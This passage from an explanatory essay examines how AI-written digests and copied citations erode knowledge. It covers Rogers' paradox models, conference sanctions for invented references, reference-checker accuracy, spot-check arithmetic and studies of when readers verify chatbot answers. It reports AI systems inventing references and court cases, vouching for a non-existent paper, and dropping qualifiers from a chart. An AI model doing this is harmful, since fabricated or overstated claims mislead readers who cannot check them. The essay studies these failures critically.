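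Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They assume that AI output gets worse as more people use AI, because new models train on the output of old ones. In one of their examples, everybody would do a task well without AI, for an average payoff of 2.5. With AI, half of them switch to it because it is easier, and the average payoff falls to 2.25. The loss follows from the assumed decline in quality. So far, AI models have improved greatly while their use has grown, so other improvements must have outweighed any such decline.

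### Rogers' paradox

In a simpler model, copying can fail to benefit a population even when everyone copies perfectly. In 1988 Alan Rogers described a population in a changing world whose members either find out for themselves what works, which takes effort, or copy someone else, which takes none. While copying is rare, copiers do better because they get the same knowledge without the effort. More people therefore copy, fewer bring in new information, and more of the copies are out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than people who learn directly. At that point, the population is no better off than if nobody had been able to copy, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

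Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people with and without an AI system that learns from the whole population at once. The long-run level of collective knowledge was 0.58 in both cases. Making AI even easier to use compared with copying other people did not change this.

Blocking access whenever the AI was likely to do worse than direct learning reduced people's reliance on it but did not raise collective knowledge. It helped more to let people see the AI's answer and then, if it was bad, learn for themselves. Collins and colleagues also found that an AI that updated too rarely lowered collective knowledge, especially when the world changed quickly. The averaging model leaves out this harm from slow updating.

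In another version, each use of the AI made a person 10% less successful at learning directly. Collective knowledge then fell below the level reached when people checked AI answers without losing skill. It stayed high if people could also learn from one another, which carried a larger penalty, because they gradually moved away from the AI. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports that directing each learner to a suitable source also resolved the paradox in a simulation with several AI systems.

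*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) derives exact formulas for a similar loop. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it yourself takes c worth of effort. If the AI's accuracy is above 1 − c, more people ask it, fewer write down anything new, and its accuracy falls. If it is below, people go back to finding answers themselves, so the accuracy settles at 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the AI ends up 70% accurate, and people gain 0.7 on average, the same as they would without it.

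If 5% of facts change with each new version of the AI, 12% of people must still learn directly to keep the AI at that level. If the AI writes 30% of the text that its successor learns from, the figure rises to about 18%. An AI that gives whatever answer most of its sources give needs even more new information, because sources with the new fact must outnumber those with the old one before the AI will report it. A digest that follows the majority of web pages has the same weakness.

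Le also separates two kinds of loss. A *lossy* copy is a worse version of something still true, such as a summary that has dropped a hedge, and better summarising can prevent it. Better summarising cannot prevent a *stale* copy, which accurately repeats something that is no longer true, such as a digest of a paper that a journal has since retracted.

The strict form of the paradox holds only if the cost of learning is the same for everyone. When Le let the cost vary between people from 0 to 0.6, with the same average of 0.3, people gained 0.84 on average with AI and 0.70 without it. The benefit went to those who found learning for themselves hardest. AI digests could therefore benefit laypeople even if specialists gained nothing from them.

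Cheap checking provides another way out. If people can check an answer against the world for 0.05 and find out for themselves only when it is wrong, the AI's accuracy and the average gain both rise to 0.93. But checking pays an individual only if

(1 − a)(1 − c)

is greater than its cost, where a is the AI's accuracy. At 95% accuracy the expected benefit is 0.035, which is less than 0.05, so a self-interested reader would stop checking. Better digests thus give each reader less reason to open the source, while other people still benefit whenever somebody does.

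### Which assumptions researchers have measured

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| How much each step in a chain loses | Measured in experiments, but it depends heavily on the writer and the instructions |
| How many readers open the source | Measured, at about 1% for links in AI Overviews |
| How many of them notice an error and get it corrected | Assumed |
| Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes | Partly measured, through the papers they choose to cite |
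| How much each group relies on AI and influences its training | Assumed by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, who leave experiments to future work |
| How AI models lose facts or keep outdated ones | Measured in small models |
| How sharply people cut their effort when AI advice improves | Unmeasured |
| What checking an answer costs compared with finding out directly | Assumed |

Le tested the part of his theory that concerns AI models. He trained a small language model on texts about 2,000 fictional people and the cities they lived in, then trained each new version on a mixture of new texts and the previous version's output. Between versions, some of the people moved. He predicted the effect of these moves using results from a simulated world in which nobody moved. For people whom the texts mentioned only occasionally, his predicted rates of correct and outdated answers were within about three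 percentage points of the actual rates on average. The formulas for how people choose between asking, checking and learning have not been tested this way.

The best evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found that people posted about 25% fewer questions there in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also cite evidence that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT was a good substitute.

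Both findings fit the model, but they don't show that public knowledge is shrinking. Programmers may be solving the same problems in private chats and company documents. They may also be using the time they save to solve harder problems and publish the solutions. Studies have found that workers get more done with AI, but haven't measured what those workers add to public knowledge.

Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating how strongly people react by following teams or firms that introduce AI assistants at different times and recording their public contributions before and after. Such a study would have to separate people who contribute a little less from those who stop altogether, because those who stop matter more for a collapse. It would show only the short-run response, and norms may take years to adjust. Nobody has yet observed the model's most distinctive prediction, which is that AI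 advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing.

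## Verification norms and the evidence that they work

In the models of copying, checks that take little effort benefit everyone, but a self-interested reader stops making them once digests are accurate enough. Under a verification norm, people are expected to check anyway, or the job goes to someone with more reason to do it. The checker can be the person who writes a claim, the organisation that decides whether to publish it, the reader, or the company whose system writes the digest.

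### Citing only what you have read

The basic rule for writers is to cite only what they have read. Fortune (2026) describes references as a way for researchers to show that they have "actually read and engaged with" earlier work. Wikipedia's rule for its editors, "say where you read it", applies when they haven't read the original. Someone who knows the 1980 opioid letter only from a textbook should cite the textbook. Academic writers can name both works, as in "Porter and Jick, 1980, as cited in Smith, 2012".

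Naming the intermediate source shows readers how far removed the writer was from the evidence. In the literature on beta amyloid, this would have shown how much of the support came through a few reviews. It also helps anyone who finds a mistake trace where it may have started.

A page number or quoted passage lets the reader check a claim by reading a paragraph instead of a whole paper. A writer usually has to open the source to supply one. But writers can copy page numbers from each other, and a language model can invent them.

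No known trial has tested these rules, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Decades of published warnings did not measurably reduce quotation errors in medicine. One reason may be that only the writer knows whether they followed the rule. A writer who admits to a shortcut with "as cited in" also looks less well read than one who silently copies the reference.

People who support the norm can also break it by accident. In *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*, Schneider (2025) quotes a speech in which Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, called for rigour in citing. Thorp said a recent study had found that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the cited paper. The study, by Baethge and Jergas, covered only medicine, and about half of the errors it counted were minor.

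### Sanctions for invented references

Publishers and conference organisers can check references themselves and penalise authors for invented ones. An outside analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post on the affair, lists retraction, correction by the authors and automatic rejection in future as possible responses, and describes the NeurIPS board as uncertain. According to Fortune, long-standing academic norms would in principle justify rejecting a paper for a single fabricated citation.

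An invented reference strongly suggests that nobody checked the reference list, but it is weak evidence that the results are wrong. A dental paper cited Cabanac for an article he never wrote, and its conclusions did not change when the journal corrected the reference. Organisers who can't inspect every experiment may reasonably treat an invented reference as a warning sign. Rejecting the paper for it punishes carelessness, which is a legitimate aim, but doesn't show whether the findings are sound.

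The rules became stricter during 2026. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors are now responsible for every reference, and invented citations breach the code of conduct. The table compares the rules of ICLR, another machine learning conference, with those of ACL and EACL, two conferences on language technology. It also includes arXiv's rule, from CERN Courier (2026), and EMNLP's, from *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a post by Paperpal, a company that sells a reference checker.

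| Venue | What counts as a violation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | "Incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as an invented reference | One-year suspension, after which some authors must first submit peer-reviewed work |
| ICLR 2026 | Invented references | Rejection, for a breach of the ethics code |
| ACL 2026 | References that human reviewers confirmed do not exist | Rejection of more than 100 accepted papers, which must go through normal resubmission |
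| EMNLP 2026 | One title that does not exist, or three references with at least half of the authors wrong | Rejection, with no second attempt at that year's conference |
| EACL 2027 | Any reference that the organisers cannot verify | Possible rejection, and possible exclusion of all the authors in 2027 and 2028 |

EMNLP's second test catches references that combine a real title with false authors, which made up more than half of the invented references in the computing education audit. It requires three such references, so one faulty database entry won't get a paper rejected. EACL's rule is harsher, since a single unverifiable reference may be enough for rejection. That could penalise an author who cites a real but obscure work, such as an untranslated book or a local government report, unless the organisers search carefully.

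arXiv usually holds co-authors jointly responsible for one author's carelessness, provided that they agreed to be listed. For papers by collaborations of thousands of scientists, it leaves the main punishment to the collaboration, though it may still suspend the person who submitted the paper.

#### Whether the penalties deter anyone

ACL's experience suggests that a rule has little effect without a systematic check. Its reviewers spotted invented references in many submissions, which were rejected as a result. But more than 100 papers with such references still passed review, and the organisers found them only when they ran an automated check on the final versions.

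EMNLP provides something closer to a before-and-after comparison. In its *Call for Main Conference Papers*, the organisers allowed AI writing assistance but warned that they might reject papers with invented citations and bar all the authors. They later rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) puts the number of submissions in the relevant round at about 17,000. If EMNLP checked all of them, it rejected about 1.5%, whereas Sakai's team had found invented references in 3.7% of the papers at the last language technology conference of 2025.

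The warning may have deterred some authors, but this comparison can't establish that, because the two checks used different methods and one covered submissions while the other covered published papers. The organisers may also have missed many cases. Thirty-five of the 1,166 authors had more than one paper rejected, and EMNLP plans to recommend further restrictions on them for 2027.

Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught, which was low at arXiv before the new policy because moderation missed most invented references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that testing and installing tools is a bigger difficulty than a lack of them. Each tool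 is useful only briefly because AI changes and authors adapt.

Authors can defeat the purpose of the rules. The easiest way to avoid a penalty is to run a checker and replace any invented reference with a real paper on the same topic, without reading it. The reference list then passes, but the citation may still be wrong. At arXiv's estimated rate for August 2025, a paper with 30 references would contain about 0.12 invented ones. If it cited each source once and had the error rate of medical papers, it would contain about five quotation errors. The new penalties target the rarer problem because it is much easier to prove.

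#### Invented cases in court

Courts have an advantage over journals because the opposing side has a strong reason to look up every case a lawyer cites, and so will often catch errors that a neutral reader would miss. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York, the airline's lawyers could not find several decisions cited in the other side's brief. ChatGPT had invented them, and the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who put invented cases before a court could face contempt proceedings. Invented cases have kept appearing in filings despite the publicity and fines.

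### How well automated checkers work

Automated reference checkers work much like the large audits of invented references. They look up each entry in scholarly databases and flag any that are missing or differ too much from the record. Some also search the web for doubtful entries.

For their review, Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified all the references by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong authors, wrong identifiers and works that nobody could find.

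| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

The tools that caught the most problems also raised many false alarms. HalRef flagged sound references about as often as bad ones, so in this test its flags were almost useless for telling them apart. It accepts only one style of PDF or a prepared reference file, which may have hurt its results. HalluCiteChecker, which Sakai's team built, uses only three databases, mostly for computing and related fields.

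False alarms matter more in ordinary use than in the test, where about a third of the references had problems. If 10,000 references contain 39 invented ones, as arXiv's estimated rate implies, Hallucinator would catch about 34 of them but wrongly flag about 3,900 real references, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. The real figure is probably better, because three documents are a small sample and some of the false alarms came from misread PDFs. But even a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of real references would raise about three false alarms for every invented reference it caught. ACL therefore had people confirm each flag before rejecting a paper, and EACL plans to do the same.

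#### Checking whether the source supports the claim

Database matching cannot reveal a quotation error, because the cited paper exists. To find one, a program has to obtain the text of the source, pick out the passages most relevant to the citing sentence and judge whether they support its claim. Sarol, Schneider and their colleagues labelled a collection of biomedical citations for developing such programs, and in 2025 they presented research on using large language models to detect quotation errors.

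In the audits of AI digests, language models nearly always agreed with humans about factual claims, but agreed much less often about whether conclusions were overstated. Automatic checking therefore seems dependable for plain facts but much less so for the scope and strength of a finding, which is also where AI digests perform worst.

The overlap is a problem if similar models write and check the digest. Suppose the writer makes errors in 10% of claims. If the checker has unrelated weaknesses and misses one error in ten, 1% of the claims remain wrong. If it misses six in ten because it misreads the same passages as the writer, 6% remain wrong, and readers may trust the text more because it has been checked. A checker should also compare each claim with the source itself. ChatGPT vouched for the non-existent paper that Tay asked about because it relied on other texts about the paper.

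### How many claims to spot-check

An editor who cannot check everything can check a random sample. If a share p of claims is wrong and the editor recognises every error, the chance that n checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this chance to reach 95%, the editor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

checks, rounded up. For low error rates, this is roughly 3/p.

| Type of error | Rate | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
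|---|---|---|
| Any quotation error in medical papers | 17% | 17 |
| Unsupported claims in AI Overviews | 11% | 26 |
| Major quotation errors in medical papers | 8% | 36 |
| Overview claims that a cited page contradicts | 2.7% | 110 |
| Non-existent references on arXiv | 0.39% | 767 |

These numbers suit a large collection, such as a year of AI summaries on a news site. The editor should spread the checks across many summaries, because errors tend to cluster. If 26 checks find nothing, the error rate is probably below 11%, but it may not be zero. If the editor recognises only half of the errors, finding one at the 11% rate takes 53 checks instead of 26.

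The arithmetic is slightly different within a single document, because the editor draws from a fixed number of claims and doesn't check any of them twice. If four of a paper's 40 citations are wrong, the editor must check 21 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one is wrong, the editor must check 38. Spot checks are therefore good at identifying careless authors but bad at finding an isolated mistake, even if it is the one that matters most. It would be more sensible to check every claim on which the conclusion depends, and then a random sample of the others.

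Checking a small sample could still change how authors behave. If a journal announced that it would check five citations in every paper, it would have about a 60% chance of finding an error when the author's error rate was 17%, compared with 10% when the rate was 2%. This would give authors a reason to reread their sources before submitting.

The main obstacle is labour. At ten minutes per check, five checks on each of the 17,000 papers would take about 14,000 hours. ACL Rolling Review already has far more submissions than its reviewers can handle. Sakai and colleagues add that conferences have lowered the qualifications for reviewers, who often get many papers on unfamiliar topics and little time to review them. Reviewers can have their own papers rejected if they submit reviews late, so they have good reason to skip the reference list.

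Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has limited the number of papers it reviews. An author who supplies a qualified reviewer or organiser is guaranteed a review, and other papers enter a lottery for any remaining places. This may give reviewers more time for each paper, but it is harder on newcomers. Authors with no available publication record wrote 38% of the submissions in the May round.

Journals could make citations easier to check by asking authors to supply the sentence or table in the source that supports each important claim. Each check would then take reviewers a minute or two, and authors would have to open their sources. The extra work would fall on the people who chose the citations, though authors without access to a good library would find the rule harder to follow.

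### When readers check

The usual norms for readers are to open the source when the stakes are high and to compare independent sources. The first rule makes economic sense. Suppose a check takes five minutes and would reveal any contradiction between an answer and its source. At the 2.7% contradiction rate in AI Overviews, checking is worthwhile if a mistake would be worse for the reader than losing about three hours. By that standard, few people should check a film's release date, but anyone taking a medicine should check the dose.

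Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested when people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. The answer was right for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot named either a tigress from Champawat or, wrongly, a type of mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or use any other site. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

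Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one page that was not an AI tool on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on only some. They were more likely to check if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but whether the answer was wrong made no detectable difference. Advice to check answers that look suspicious would therefore have helped them little. A rule based on stakes is more practical, because readers usually know what they intend to do with an answer even if they can't tell whether it is right.

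People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions, so some participants may have lost trust because they had checked and found mistakes. The experiment also made checking unusually easy and attractive, with a search button beside each question and a small payment for the task. In ordinary browsing, people who see an AI Overview rarely click its sources.

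Opening more ordinary web pages did not make participants measurably more accurate, partly because the researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results and taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in those results. Checking would probably help more with everyday questions. Participants who checked mostly ran their own searches, and hardly anyone compared the answer with its source. Only 1% of the ordinary pages that people opened were ones the chatbot had linked to.

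Participants who consulted other AI tools did better overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first answer was right, in which case a second system helped people accept it. When the first answer was wrong, consulting another system had no significant effect. Participants chose whether to consult one, so the comparison does not prove cause and effect. Still, it fits the concern that different AI systems share some of the same faults.

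Searching can even make matters worse. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which people who searched online to evaluate news were 18% to 22% more likely to believe false or misleading articles. If a false story has spread widely, a search for its key words may return more copies of it. Readers who count those copies as independent evidence make the mistake that Locke described.

#### Teaching people to check

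People can learn to search more effectively. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers quickly left a site to find out what others said about it, a habit Wineburg and McGrew call *lateral reading*. The historians and students more often stayed on the page, where a professional design or an official-sounding name could mislead them.

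Wineburg, McGrew and their colleagues then tested whether schools could teach this habit. In their 2022 study of 499 high school students, those who received six lessons on it improved significantly more at judging online sources than students in comparable classes without the lessons. Other schools could realistically do the same, since ordinary teachers gave the lessons in their regular classrooms. But the tests measured what students could do when asked, not how often they would do it at home.

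Lateral reading also solves only part of the problem with AI digests. It can show a reader that an industry group runs the site an answer cites, but not that the answer has dropped a hedge from an excellent study, because what the reader learns about the journal will be reassuring. To catch the missing hedge, the reader has to open the study and compare it with the answer. A fair test would give students digests with missing hedges and wrong patient groups, and measure whether training helps them find the errors.

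### What the builders of digests can do

Companies can make checking easier for everybody by linking to the exact sentence that supports an answer, which would save readers from searching a long document. In the copying model, the effort of checking an answer that was 95% accurate (0.05) exceeded the benefit (0.035). If a link to the exact passage halved the effort to 0.025, checking would be worthwhile again. This is only a prediction, and better links might not change people's habits, since people hardly used the source links that Yazan's chatbot always provided.

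Companies can also write digests that need less checking, by stating whom a study covered and how many studies disagree. Singha Roy and colleagues got better results with full documents and better instructions, which is good evidence that builders can improve the text. Their test did not include readers, so it doesn't show whether clearer statements of scope and disagreement would help people judge a claim or whether people would skip them.

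The style of an answer matters too. Half of Yazan's participants used a neutral chatbot, and the others used one that added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". When the answer was wrong, the odds of participants agreeing with it were about twice as high with the friendly version. The two groups' accuracy on those questions did not differ significantly, so the effect needs replication. If it holds up, a company could reduce misplaced trust by making its chatbot less effusive, although it might be reluctant if customers like the warmth.

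### Readers who cannot check

Advice to open the source is useful only to readers who can get hold of it and understand it. Many papers are behind paywalls, so a patient without a university login may be able to read only the abstract, which may contain the same spin as the digest. Someone who doesn't read English may need a language model to translate the paper, and then has to trust one AI system's text to check another's. A person without training in statistics may open the right page and still not know whether it supports the claim.

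Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, describe a more severe case, in which a blind person asks a model to describe a chart and may have no other access to it. Elavsky and Bearfield call the lack of any means to test the answer *verification disability*, and the resulting dependence *compelled reliance*. If the model is usually right, rejecting all of its answers would leave the person worse off than accepting them. Trusting the model is therefore reasonable, but it means accepting mistakes the person has no way of spotting.

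Elavsky and Bearfield had two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, alternately describe a chart and redraw it from the description. The chart compared wages withheld by employers with losses from other kinds of theft. It gave the figure for wages as "more than 19", because the true amount was unknown. The redrawn charts left out the "more than", and one model changed the figure to 19.1. When asked to describe the chart for a blind reader, both models left out significant information and invented an organisation as the source of the data. This demonstration used a single chart, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

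Sighted readers could have caught these errors by looking at the original, but the models wrote the descriptions for a blind reader, who could not. Elavsky and Bearfield want designers to look for alternatives that do not depend entirely on generative models. For example, a publisher could put a table of the data next to the chart, which a blind person could check with a screen reader without asking a model.
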